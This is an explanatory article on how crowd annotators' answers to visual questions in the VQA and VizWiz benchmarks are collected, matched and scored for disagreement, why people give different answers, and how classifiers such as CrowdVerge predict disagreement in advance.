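# Predicting when annotators will disagree on benchmark answers, and what disagreement means for evaluation labels

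## How benchmark answers are collected and how disagreement is measured

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a fixed set of questions, a stored answer to each, and a rule for comparing a system's output with the stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark more abstractly, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

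The person who writes a mathematics problem for a benchmark can usually work out its answer, but someone has to look at a photograph to answer a question about the color of a shirt in it. Dataset builders often give this job to crowd annotators, people they recruit online and pay per task. Any one annotator may be careless or mistaken, so builders ask several people the same question and combine their responses into a ground-truth label, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct.

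Annotators often give different answers to the same question. Some of this disagreement is predictable. Before anyone has answered, a model given only the question and its image can estimate how likely people are to disagree. The accuracy of this estimate depends on what counts as disagreement, and therefore on how benchmark builders collect and compare the answers.

### Reliability and validity

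The usual way to combine responses is to keep the most common one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls the result a "silver label", to distinguish it from the "gold labels" that experts often supply. Neither is ground truth in the strict sense, which is the true value of what the annotation is meant to capture. That value may be unknown or contested, and some questions may have no single true value.

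Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation is a form of measurement, so it can be judged like any other measurement, by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which a repeat would give the same result, and validity is the extent to which the result captures what it is supposed to capture. Suppose ten people count the birds in a photograph and all answer eight because they miss a ninth in deep shadow. A second group of ten would probably also answer eight, so the label is highly reliable even though it is wrong.

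Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the same idea as an equation, which they adapt from psychology and survey research:

observed label = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true label, β is error that comes from the item itself (a blurred image, an ambiguous sentence), ρ is the annotator's consistent tendencies, and σ is temporary circumstances such as fatigue or distraction. Short verbal answers can't be added like numbers, so for them the equation is mainly a useful way to classify what influences an answer. Comparing annotators with one another cannot reveal β, because it is the same for everyone who labels the item. In classical test theory, the branch of psychology behind the equation, reliability is defined as the proportion of the variance in observed scores that is due to the true scores.

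Agreement between annotators is therefore evidence about only one kind of reliability. Another kind, test-retest reliability, is whether the same annotator gives the same label on another day. Researchers rarely measure it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing so. Without repeat answers from the same people, ρ and σ are hard to tell apart, since two annotators may differ because they see the matter differently or because one of them was tired.

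The distinction applies to whole benchmarks as well as single labels. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) classes annotator error and the leaking of test questions into training data as threats to a benchmark's reliability. It also points out that a reliable benchmark can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning.

### VQA and VizWiz

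Most research on predicting disagreement uses visual questions, which pair an image with a question about it. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the larger of the two main datasets from 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and 50,000 clip-art scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote three questions for each image. In pilot studies, the team had asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a smart robot would find hard, and the robot version produced the most interesting and varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could already recognize objects, scenes, facial expressions and colors, and included the line "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" Workers were also asked to write something that "any human can easily answer" while looking at the picture.

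Ten other workers then answered each question. They were told to give "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", to be matter-of-fact and to keep their opinions out of it. They also marked whether they thought they had answered correctly (no, maybe or yes). About 89% of the answers to questions about photographs are a single word. *CrowdVerge* (Gurari and Grauman, 2017), the paper that introduced the prediction problem, reports pay of $0.006 per answer. When Gurari and Grauman reused the procedure for their own collection, workers took 17 seconds on average.

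A second version of the dataset, which several later experiments use, adds pairs of images that have different answers to the same question. Its public training and validation files hold 658,111 questions, again with ten answers each. For every question, the VQA files also list the most frequent answer and an answer type (yes/no, number or other).

VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked because they wanted the answers. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) took them from a phone application that let users take a picture and speak a question about it. Over four years, 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions. The team kept only entries that users had agreed to share, then removed any that might expose private information or lacked a usable question, which left 31,173. The most common question is "What is this?" Many of the photographs are blurred, badly lit or badly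 framed because the photographers could not check them.

The users had originally received answers from several sources, including crowd workers and social media. Gurari and colleagues collected ten new answers per question for the dataset from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They followed the VQA procedure but also let workers reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were one of these two replies. The answers represent the common sense of sighted people, as Gurari and colleagues intended, so all ten workers may agree on "can" even when the user wanted to know what was inside it.

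### From typed answers to matching strings

Measuring agreement requires a rule for when two typed answers count as the same. The rules in VQA's *Results Format Overview* convert all letters to lower case, turn number words into digits, delete "a", "an" and "the", and restore missing apostrophes, so that "dont" becomes "don't". They replace most other punctuation with a space, but keep decimal points, colons (for times such as 2:50 pm) and apostrophes (so that "girl's" does not become "girls"). The released answers have also been through a spelling corrector. Two processed answers agree only if every character is identical, so "The Two Dogs." and "2 dogs" count as the same answer because both become "2 dogs".

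Exact matching is also common outside visual question benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used it to score at least some responses.

String matching overstates disagreement because people word the same answer differently. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that answers varied even when every annotator was confident, and gave "happy" and "joyful" as an example. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) adds the examples of "batter" and "batsman", and of a picture of one woman whose recorded answer is "women". String matching also gives models too little credit for correct answers. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) classified 400 cases in which at least four out of five people judged a model's response correct but at most one of the ten recorded answers matched it. The causes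 included synonyms and questions with several good answers, where the annotators had mentioned other aspects of the scene. Because the study selected only such failures, it shows what kinds of mismatch occur but not how often.

Looser matching rules can count different answers as the same. Agrawal and colleagues rejected matching by word vectors, numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together, because such methods often group "left" with "right". Automatic lists of alternatives can also be too broad. The list that the 2021 paper built for "women" includes the much vaguer "people". Gurari and Grauman kept exact matching and treated the agreement they counted as a lower bound, reasoning that better language processing could only find more. That holds as long as identical strings mean the same thing, which is nearly always a safe assumption for answers this short,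 though two people who both type "left" may have different sides in mind.

### Three measures of disagreement

Once the answer strings are final, each question has a count for each answer, such as seven for "white" and three for "tan". Researchers reduce these counts to a single value in three main ways.

Gurari and Grauman label a question "agreement" if at least nine of its ten answers are identical, and "disagreement" otherwise. They allow one different answer because it could be careless or spam.

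Yang, Grauman and Gurari (2018), in *Visual Question Answer Diversity*, use answer entropy, which takes account of how many different answers there are and how the annotators divide among them. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who gave answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when all ten agree and log₂ 10, or 3.32, when they give ten different answers.

The third measure comes from medicine, where Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, wanted to find eye photographs on which doctors would give different grades. It is the chance that two random draws from the recorded answers differ:

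D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Each pᵢ² is the chance that both draws give answer i, so the sum is the chance that the draws match. Raghu and colleagues also use the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large disagreements. Variance only works for answers that lie on a scale, so it can't be used for answers like "white" and "tan".

For the seven-three split, entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits, and the chance that two answers differ is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. The table gives the same calculations for other splits.

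| Split of ten answers | Nine-of-ten rule | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | agreement | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | agreement | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 7–3 | disagreement | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 5–5 | disagreement | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7–1–1–1 | disagreement | 1.36 | 0.48 |
| ten different answers | disagreement | 3.32 | 0.90 |

The nine-of-ten rule puts everything from a seven-three split to ten different answers in one class. Entropy and the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ distinguish these cases, but they do not always rank questions the same way. A five-five split has lower entropy than seven matching answers and three different one-off answers, but a slightly higher chance that two draws differ. Entropy gives more weight to rare answers, so it rises quickly with one-off replies and is inflated more when string matching counts typing variants as separate answers.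 The pairwise chance depends mostly on the most common answers.

### Sampling noise in ten answers

Ten annotators are a small sample, and another ten would have produced a somewhat different split. Suppose 85% of all possible annotators would give the same answer to a question. If the ten answer independently, the chance that all of them give that answer is 0.85¹⁰, or 0.197, and the chance that exactly nine do is 10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15, or 0.347. The question is therefore labeled "agreement" under the nine-of-ten rule about 54% of the time, and two separate groups of ten would give it the same label only about half the time. Even a model that estimated the 85% exactly could predict the label little better than chance.

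Questions further from the borderline are steadier. With a true share of 95% the pass rate is 91%, and with 70% it is 15%.

Finer measures have the same problem. If the remaining 15% of annotators all share one alternative answer, the true entropy of the question is 0.61 bits. The entropy of a sample of ten will be 0 bits about a fifth of the time, when nobody dissents, and 0.88 bits or more nearly as often. The pairwise measure is also too low on average, because its formula allows the same annotator to be drawn twice and counts that as agreement. With ten answers, this happens one time in ten. Multiplying by 10/9 corrects for it, which raises the seven-three split from 0.42 to 0.47 and the nine-one split from 0.18 to 0.20.

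All of this concerns reliability. Collecting more answers per question would reduce the noise, but it would not correct a count that is wrong because annotators miss the ninth bird in the shadows.

### How common disagreement is

Gurari and Grauman studied 461,360 visual questions with ten answers each, and counted annotators as agreeing on a question when at least nine gave the same answer. Annotators agreed on 53% of the questions and disagreed on 47%, although the writers of nearly all the questions had been told to ask what any human could easily answer.

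Requiring all ten answers to match would move about one question in six from "agreement" to "disagreement". Answers are unanimous on roughly 37% of the questions, based on a weighted average of the percentages that Gurari and Grauman publish for each part of the data.

When annotators disagree, they typically split among a few answers, each with some support. Most questions received one, two or three different answers, in decreasing order of frequency. Agrawal and colleagues report averages of 2.70 different answers for photographs and 2.39 for clip-art scenes. *Visual Question* (Gurari and Grauman, 2016), an earlier version of the CrowdVerge study, found that all annotators gave different answers on only 1% of the questions about photographs, and that no three annotators gave the same answer on 5%. How often annotators disagree also depends on the type of answer. For photographs, they disagree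 least often on yes/no questions.

The overall figure almost entirely reflects VQA, where at most one person dissented on 51.6% of questions about photographs and 57.6% of questions about clip-art scenes. Only 1,499 questions in the sample, about 0.3% of the total, came from blind users, who asked them because they needed an answer. At most one person dissented on only 20% of these, even though Gurari and Grauman had cleaned the answers more thoroughly, deleting filler such as "it is" and merging "dr pepper" with "dr pepper soda", which can only have raised agreement.

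## Why people give different answers to the same question

Careful people may answer a question about a photograph differently because the image is too blurred to read or the question has two meanings. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers to name the causes of disagreement for 44,955 visual questions. They also trained a model to predict the causes from the question and image.

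### Nine causes

The study used a fixed list of nine causes. Six came from earlier research on crowdsourcing and two from work on VizWiz. Bhattacharya and colleagues added the ninth, differing detail, after reading a sample of answers. They then tested the list on 100 VizWiz questions, with an "other" option and a comment box, and workers suggested no further causes.

The first six causes in the table lie in the question or image, and the last three in the answers.

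| Cause | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality image | The picture is too small, blurred or otherwise poor | An out-of-focus photograph of a food label |
| Answer not present | The picture is good but does not contain the answer, so some people guess | "Has the milk expired?", when the date is on the far side of the carton |
| Invalid question | There is no proper question | A recording that breaks off after "what" |
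| Difficulty | The question needs expertise, special skill or a lot of effort | Whether a bug bite caused a rash, or how many sheep are in a full field |
| Ambiguity | The image and question are fine, but together they have more than one valid reading | "What is this?" about a picture of several objects |
| Subjectivity | The question asks for an opinion | "Does this picture look scary?" |
| Synonyms | People express the same idea in different words | "round" and "circular" |
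| Differing detail | People express the same idea more or less specifically | "plane" and "Boeing" |
| Spam | Someone gives an inadequate answer to a simple question | "no" in reply to "What color is the bus?" |

The example of the scary picture comes from an earlier list by Gurari and Grauman, which gave eight reasons that answers differ. That list left out poor photographs and invalid questions, and it counted ambiguous questions and ambiguous pictures as separate reasons.

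Some of the nine causes are hard to tell apart. If a user photographs a banknote and asks "What is this?", people may answer "money", "currency" or "10 dollar bill". The first two answers are near-synonyms and the third is more detailed, but the question is also ambiguous because the user has not said how specific the answer should be.

### How often each cause applies

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied why answers differed on 29,921 questions from VizWiz and a random sample of 15,034 from the second version of VQA. Every question had at least two different answers after string matching, so the data include the nine-to-one splits that Gurari and Grauman count as agreement. Five workers looked at each question with its image and ten answers. They ticked every cause they thought applied and had to tick at least one. A cause counted if at least two of the five workers chose it.

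By this rule, ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, differing levels of detail to 72.9%, synonyms to 68.3% and spam to 1.1%. The causes ranked similarly in the two datasets, with two exceptions. Workers blamed a poor photograph for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions but 2.6% of the VQA questions. Difficulty applied to about 3% of VizWiz questions and 12% of VQA questions, whose writers had been trying to stump a robot.

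These percentages add up to far more than 100 because most questions had several causes. More than 55% had exactly three, usually ambiguity, synonyms and differing detail. To measure how strongly one cause *a* goes with another cause *b*, Bhattacharya and colleagues adapted a formula from psychology:

[P(b | a) − P(b | not a)] / [1 − P(b | not a)]

The score compares P(b | a), the share of questions with cause *a* that also have cause *b*, with P(b | not a), the share of questions without *a* that have *b*. It is 0 if *b* is equally common in both groups and 1 if every question with *a* also has *b*. When *a* is synonyms and *b* is differing detail, the score is 0.92 on VizWiz and 0.76 on VQA. When *b* is ambiguity instead, it is about 0.85 on both datasets.

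The three leading causes often appear together, so the 81.3% for ambiguity can't be read as the share of disagreement that ambiguity produces. For example, workers who saw the answers "money", "currency" and "10 dollar bill" could reasonably select all three causes.

Invalid questions also tend to have missing answers. The score from an invalid question to an answer missing from the image is 0.89 on VizWiz and 0.87 on VQA. The score in the other direction is only 0.44 on VizWiz and 0.20 on VQA, so workers often considered a question valid even though the image did not contain the answer.

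### The causes are themselves crowd judgments

The workers who named the causes often disagreed with one another. Bhattacharya and colleagues used three measures of similarity to compare each worker with the others who had judged the same questions, and the typical score was about 0.5. All five workers agreed on at least one cause for 9,932 of the 29,921 VizWiz questions (33%) and 2,775 of the 15,034 VQA questions (18%).

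Counting a cause when only two of five workers select it is also lenient. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of ticking a box, at least two of the five will tick it 47% of the time, but at least three will tick it only 16% of the time. The frequencies therefore depend heavily on the threshold, especially for causes that workers found hard to identify.

People sometimes give different answers because the question is ambiguous. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco et al., 2022) re-examined visual question answering (VQA) questions that workers in a 2019 study had tagged as ambiguous. It used a stricter definition, counting a question as ambiguous only if the recorded answers respond to different underlying questions. For example, "What kind of flowers are these?" can be answered with the species ("daisy") or the color ("purple"). New annotators found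 this kind of ambiguity in only 307 of 1,249 questions (25%). Many of the others had a clear meaning, but the picture did not contain enough information to answer them.

The 25% is not an estimate for all the tagged questions, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deliberately picked questions whose answers fell into balanced groups, which should have raised the figure. But they also found that once someone settles on one reading of a question, it becomes hard to see another, so the annotators probably missed some ambiguous questions. In a pilot, pairs of crowd workers agreed on whether a question was ambiguous 73.5% of the time on average.

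People may also give different answers because they are looking at different parts of the picture. *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) tested this by having workers outline the region that supported each answer. It covered 5,825 questions from VQA and VizWiz that had at least two answers, each given by two or more people. For most questions, the different answers referred to the same region, as when people call the same cloth "khaki", "tan" or "brown". The regions differed for only 15.7% of the questions (22% on VizWiz and 7% on VQA), and even then they usually overlapped.

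Chen and colleagues had to leave out answers that depended on several separate regions or for which two workers drew clearly different outlines. This probably removed some of the most confusing pictures. There can also be ambiguity in the stricter sense when people look at the same region, since "daisy" and "purple" describe the same flowers.

The ranking of causes is not settled. *Let's Agree to Disagree*, a small study by Banerjee, Ojha and Gurari, sorted 144 visual questions using a list of six causes. Subjectivity was the main cause on VQA, and missing visual evidence was the main cause on VizWiz. The list also included ambiguity, synonyms and differing detail, the three most common causes in the 2019 study of 44,955 questions. A sample of 144 is too small to refute the 2019 ranking, but it suggests that the order depends on the sample and on how workers understand the categories.

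### How much disagreement is careless

The figure for spam was only 1.1%, even though the lenient two-vote rule should have inflated it. This is evidence against an assumption dataset builders have often made, that each question has one true answer and that people who miss it are unskilled or not trying. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that better spam detection would reduce disagreement much less than work on the other causes would.

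The 1.1% is best read as a count of obviously bad answers, because spam here means an inadequate answer to a simple question. It does not cover all careless work. A lazy guess at a hard question looks much like an honest attempt, and if a hurried worker types "can" instead of reading the label, the answer is counted as a difference in detail.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a related task in which annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and explained each judgment. Five people judged whether a caption supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The same five later judged the statement against the photograph that the caption described.

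Mean confidence was 5.4 when all five annotators agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two, with almost no difference between captions and photographs. So people were less sure on contested items, but far from guessing. Careless annotators can also report high confidence, but 450 short explanations are harder to fake than 450 clicks, and the explanations often gave a recognizable reason for the label.

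The explanations also revealed differences that the labels don't show. Riedler and colleagues examined 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person for the two versions of an item. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but changed the reason for it. Agreement on a label therefore doesn't guarantee that people read an item the same way. Whether a benchmark should treat the remaining disagreement as error or as information depends on what its labels are for.

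### Predicting the causes

Bhattacharya and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which causes would apply to a question before anyone had answered it. This is harder than predicting only whether people will disagree, because the network has to estimate a separate probability for each of the nine causes and for "other".

The network works in three steps:

1. It converts the image and the question into numerical features. An object-detection network processes the image, and a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, processes the question.
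2. A visual question answering model uses these features to estimate how likely each possible answer is. Its training targets are the shares of annotators behind each answer. If seven people said "pillows", two "blanket" and one "sheets", the ideal output is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. A final layer combines the image, the question and the predicted answers into ten probabilities, one for each cause and one for "other".

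The second step exists because some causes of disagreement lie in the answers, which are not available at prediction time. If the answering model splits its confidence between "round" and "circular", the final layer can learn that synonyms are a likely cause.

Average precision measures how well each cause is predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each cause, the test questions are ranked by predicted probability. Precision at any point in the ranking is the share of questions up to that point that have the cause. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the questions that have the cause. In a random ranking, precision stays close to the overall frequency of the cause, so even random predictions score high when the cause is common.

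The network's average score over all ten labels was 44.6 on VQA and 50.0 on VizWiz, compared with 30.2 for random guessing on both. The table gives the scores for the nine causes.

| Cause | VQA: random | VQA: network | VizWiz: random | VizWiz: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality image | 3.7 | 11.6 | 23.6 | 65.6 |
| Answer not present | 22.4 | 60.0 | 33.7 | 77.4 |
| Invalid question | 15.1 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 56.5 |
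| Difficulty | 14.6 | 30.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Ambiguity | 95.2 | 96.5 | 74.7 | 89.7 |
| Subjectivity | 14.2 | 24.9 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Synonyms | 65.0 | 89.7 | 66.6 | 90.4 |
| Differing detail | 69.4 | 85.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Spam | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The highest score on VQA, 96.5 for ambiguity, is one of the least informative. Nearly every VQA question in the study was tagged for ambiguity, so a random ranking already scores 95.2. The network gained 1.3 points out of a possible 4.8, or 27% of the available improvement. Its score for synonyms on VQA was lower, but it gained 24.7 points out of a possible 35.0, or 71%. On VizWiz, where ambiguity was less common, the network achieved 59% of the available improvement for ambiguity.

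Subjectivity and difficulty were much harder to predict. On VQA, the network made only 12% of the possible improvement for subjectivity and 18% for difficulty. None of the variants that Bhattacharya and colleagues tried reached 26 for subjectivity or 32 for difficulty on either dataset. The researchers suggest that models need a better grasp of abstract concepts such as common sense. Noisy labels may also be partly responsible, because if workers can't agree on which questions are subjective, even a model that understood the questions perfectly would not match their votes.

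The value of each input depended on the dataset. On VQA, the question alone gave a mean score of 43.5 and the image alone gave 31.9, barely above chance. On VizWiz, each alone gave about 40.5. The image was especially useful there for spotting poor photographs, scoring 55.4 by itself. Adding the predicted answers to the question and image raised the mean from 43.2 to 44.6 on VQA and from 45.7 to 50.0 on VizWiz.

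Replacing the predicted answers with the real ones made little difference (44.1 on VQA and 50.7 on VizWiz). Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest this may be because the answering model's probabilities contain more information than ten human answers do, or because the network only recognized answers that appeared more than eight times in the training data, which excluded unusual ones.

### What would remove each cause

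Predicting the cause of a disagreement is useful because different causes need different remedies. An assistant that recognized the cause could ask the user for another photograph or a clearer question, or pass the matter to a person. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the VizWiz votes to build separate test sets for problems with the image, problems with the question, and mismatches between the two. Clear-cut cases are uncommon, however. Among 19,176 VizWiz questions, only 842 had at least four votes for a poor photograph and no more than two for any of six other causes, including ambiguity and synonyms.

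Better answer matching would remove disagreement that comes from synonyms, and some that comes from differing detail. The 400 correct responses that string matching had rejected in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* show roughly how much it could remove. Of these, 21% involved synonyms, 28% involved a difference in detail or wordiness, and 6% involved a shared word stem, as in "rectangle" and "rectangular". But 34% involved several valid answers about different aspects of the scene. For example, people asked what some sticks were for could answer "balance" or "pushing", which no matching rule should treat as the same.

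Matching alone would fully resolve the disagreement on few questions, because the causes lay entirely in the answers for only about 4% of the VizWiz questions and 2% of the VQA questions. These figures probably understate what matching could do, since workers readily added an ambiguity tag even when the answers were synonyms.

Accepting more answers as correct raises models' scores only slightly on VQA. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* reports gains of 0.5 and 0.8 points for two models on VQA, compared with 4.3 and 4.5 points on GQA, a dataset with one stored answer per question. The smaller gains on VQA are to be expected, since its ten annotators per question have often supplied the synonyms already.

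Rewriting a question can remove ambiguity and repair some invalid questions. It can also reduce differences in detail, for example by asking for the brand of a drink instead of "What is this?". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested rewriting on 100 examples, each with two answers based on different readings of the question. They asked people whether each answer was acceptable. With the original wording, people accepted both about equally often. When the question was rewritten to fit one reading, they accepted the matching answer significantly more often than the other. The effect was slightly weaker when a model rewrote the questions than when people did.

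Not every ambiguous question needs rewriting, as *AQuA* (2026) recognizes by separating questions whose context makes the meaning obvious from those that need clarification.

Neither remedy would fix poor photographs or missing answers. A VizWiz user can take another picture or turn the milk carton around, but a benchmark builder with a fixed set of images can only discard the question or accept "unanswerable" as its answer. More visual information also does not always reduce disagreement. When Riedler and colleagues replaced captions with photographs, disagreement fell for 63 of their 225 items and rose for 85.

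Collecting more answers reliably fixes only the disagreement caused by spam, because honest annotators outvote the spammers. Difficult questions need better-qualified annotators, because ten people who can't identify a rash can't replace a dermatologist. Subjective questions would still get different answers even with clear wording, perfect matching and expert annotators. A hundred more answers to "Does this picture look scary?" would give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides, but they would not produce a correct answer.

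## Training a classifier to predict disagreement

Gurari and Grauman designed a system, CrowdVerge, that predicts from a question and photograph alone whether a crowd will agree on an answer, and scores how likely disagreement is. It doesn't predict why people will disagree. A dataset builder who knew in advance that "Does this picture look scary?" would divide people could reword the question, drop it, or plan to keep more than one answer.

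CrowdVerge is a classifier, a model that learns from labeled examples how to sort new cases into classes. Its training labels come from the nine-of-ten rule, so a question with one dissenting answer still counts as "agreement". Its inputs are features, which are numbers that describe each question and photograph.

### The features

Gurari and Grauman chose the features by hand. They reasoned that people tend to agree when a picture draws attention to a few obvious regions and when the task is easy for someone without special training.

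One feature is the number of words in the question, since a longer question may be more precise. The other question features are the question's first two words, which often indicate what kind of answer to expect. Questions that start with "is the" can usually be answered yes or no, while those that start with "why is" can have many different explanations.

CrowdVerge turns the first two words of a question into numbers by one-hot encoding. Each word that begins a training question has its own position in a list. For a given question, the position of its first word holds a 1 and the others hold 0. A separate list does the same for second words. The two lists and the word count make 2,492 values in the 2016 version of the study by Gurari and Grauman. One-hot encoding treats all words as equally unrelated, so what the classifier learns about questions that begin "can you" does not carry over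 to "could you". Words after the second affect only the word count.

The photograph contributes just five values, which come from an existing neural network for salient object subitizing. Salient objects are those that stand out, and subitizing means recognizing a small number of things at a glance, without counting them. The values are the network's estimated probabilities that the picture contains 0, 1, 2, 3, or at least 4 salient objects of any kind. Gurari and Grauman expected these values to help because more objects compete for a viewer's attention and make counting questions harder.

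The table gives the word features for three real questions. The first comes from the 2016 study, and the other two appear in work by Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020), *Which visual questions are difficult to answer?*

| Question | Words | First two words | Recorded answers | Entropy (bits) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the woman's head blurry? | 6 | why, is | Ten different answers, including "ghost", "movement" and "not in focus" | 3.32 | disagreement |
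| How many birds? | 3 | how, many | "2" from all ten people | 0 | agreement |
| How many people can fit in the 2 buses? | 9 | how, many | "100" four times, "many" twice, and "40", "80", "200" and "lot" once each | 2.32 | disagreement |

### From features to a prediction

The main version of CrowdVerge is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on the features, such as "Is the first word 'why'?" or "Is the probability of four or more objects above 0.4?" The result of each test determines which test comes next, until there are no more tests and the tree gives a prediction. During training, an algorithm builds each tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the agreement examples from the disagreement examples.

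A single large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by growing each tree from a different random sample of the examples and choosing each test from a random subset of the features. The trees then make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the trees vote. The majority vote decides the predicted class, and the forest also gives a probability of disagreement, roughly the share of trees that voted for it. Gurari and Grauman used 25 trees and Matlab's default settings.

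Suppose the question about the woman's blurred head was not in the forest's training data. Its description contains a word count of 6, a 1 for "why" in the first list, a 1 for "is" in the second, and five object probabilities. Many trees will test for "why" early, because "why" questions in the training data so often produced different answers. If 24 of the 25 trees vote for disagreement, the score is 0.96. The photograph may have little influence on this result. The vote count is invented, but a high score is realistic. On VQA, the forest's most confident predictions of disagreement were for "why" questions, and its most confident predictions of agreement were for questions that began "what room".

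For "How many birds?", the wording is less predictive, because people usually agree on small counts and often disagree on large ones. A tree can test for "how" and "many", and then for the probability of four or more objects. If the object network assigns a fairly high probability to two objects, this path may end in "agreement". If 5 of the 25 trees voted for disagreement, the score would be 0.20. Gurari and Grauman suggest that the forest learned this combination of wording and object count, but they did not examine individual trees to confirm it.

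The forest has little information to separate the question about the buses from the one about the birds. Both begin "how many", and if the two buses are the most prominent objects in the photograph, the object probabilities could be nearly the same as for the two birds. Only the word count would then distinguish the questions. No feature represents "can fit", the phrase that makes the question about the buses a guess about capacity instead of a simple count. The forest could easily predict agreement here, even though people's numerical answers ranged from 40 to 200.

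### A neural alternative

Gurari and Grauman also trained a neural network, which can learn its own features from the full question and the photograph. They adapted it from a model that answers visual questions.

The network processes the question with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that can retain information over many words. The LSTM produces 1,024 numbers that represent the whole question, so "can fit" can influence the prediction. For the photograph, the system uses VGG16, an image-recognition network whose last layers contain 4,096 numbers about the picture. A linear transformation reduces these to 1,024, so that the two lists have the same length. The system then multiplies them position by position:

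hᵢ = qᵢ × vᵢ

Here qᵢ is the *i*th number for the question and vᵢ is the *i*th number for the photograph. A final layer converts the 1,024 products into probabilities of agreement and disagreement.

Multiplication makes the effect of the picture depend on the question. For example, training might make some qᵢ large for counting questions and close to zero for others, and the matching vᵢ large only for crowded scenes. Their product would then be large only when someone asks for a count in a crowded scene. The network could in principle learn the same combination of wording and object count that the forest gets from its hand-picked features.

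That flexibility requires many more adjustable weights. Just reducing the 4,096 image numbers to 1,024 takes about 4.2 million, and Gurari and Grauman had about 250,000 training questions. The neural version was slightly less accurate than the forest, and they suspect that it had too little training data. The forest's lead came from questions with numerical answers, for which the object-counting network had already extracted much of the relevant information.

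### Accuracy on VQA

The VQA experiment used 248,349 questions for training and 121,512 for testing. Gurari and Grauman left out the clip-art scenes because clip art avoids many of the problems of real photographs. They used the dataset's own training and validation split, which keeps all three questions about a photograph in the same set. The test photographs were therefore new to the classifier, although many of the questions would have had familiar wording.

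Both versions of CrowdVerge were compared with random scores and with the confidence of a visual question answering model. That model has much the same architecture as the neural version of CrowdVerge, but it is trained to predict the answer itself, so its confidence reflects certainty in its own answer.

The main result is average precision for finding questions with disagreement. The forest scored 27 points higher than random guessing, 12 points higher than the answering model's confidence and 3 points higher than the neural version. Random guessing scores about 48%, which is roughly the base rate, or share of questions with disagreement. The approximate scores in the table follow from this base rate and these differences.

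| Method | Average precision | Share of possible improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48 | 0% |
| Answering model's confidence | 63 | 29% |
| CrowdVerge, neural version | 72 | 47% |
| CrowdVerge, random forest | 75 | 52% |

The forest's average precision of 75 measures how well it ranks disputed questions above the rest, not the share of questions it classifies correctly. On average, about three quarters of the questions ranked at or above a disputed one were disputed.

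The forest is clearly better than chance, but a very crude ranking by answer type can achieve about half of its gain. Gurari and Grauman publish separate agreement rates for questions with yes/no, numerical and other answers. These rates imply that a list with all the "other" questions first, then the numerical ones and then the yes/no ones would have an average precision of about 63. The answer type comes from the annotators, so it is not available in advance, but a question's opening words usually indicate it. Much of what the forest learned may therefore be the difference between broad kinds of question.

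Sampling noise also limits the highest possible score, because the labels of borderline questions are almost random. Nobody has calculated that limit for average precision in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 25 points a better model could gain.

The exact cutoff seems less important. In the 2016 version of the study, Gurari and Grauman also trained the forest with a stricter label that required all ten answers to match, and its performance did not change. They don't say whether the test labels changed too. If they did, the base rate would have risen to about 64%, and the same average precision would have been a smaller improvement over chance.

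### Accuracy on VizWiz

Gurari and Grauman had only 1,499 examples from blind users, which they randomly split into 1,200 for training and 299 for testing. This was not enough to train the neural version, so they tested only the forest. The forest again predicted disagreement better than random guessing or the answering model's confidence. Its most confident predictions of disagreement included questions that began "can you".

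VizWiz scores can't be compared directly with VQA scores. Annotators disagree on about 80% of VizWiz questions, so even a random ranking has an average precision of about 80. A VizWiz score of 85 would therefore be a smaller achievement than a VQA score of 75. The VizWiz test set contained only about 60 questions with agreement, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change the result. The experiment is reasonable evidence that disagreement can be predicted for blind users' questions, but it gives only a rough idea of how accurately.

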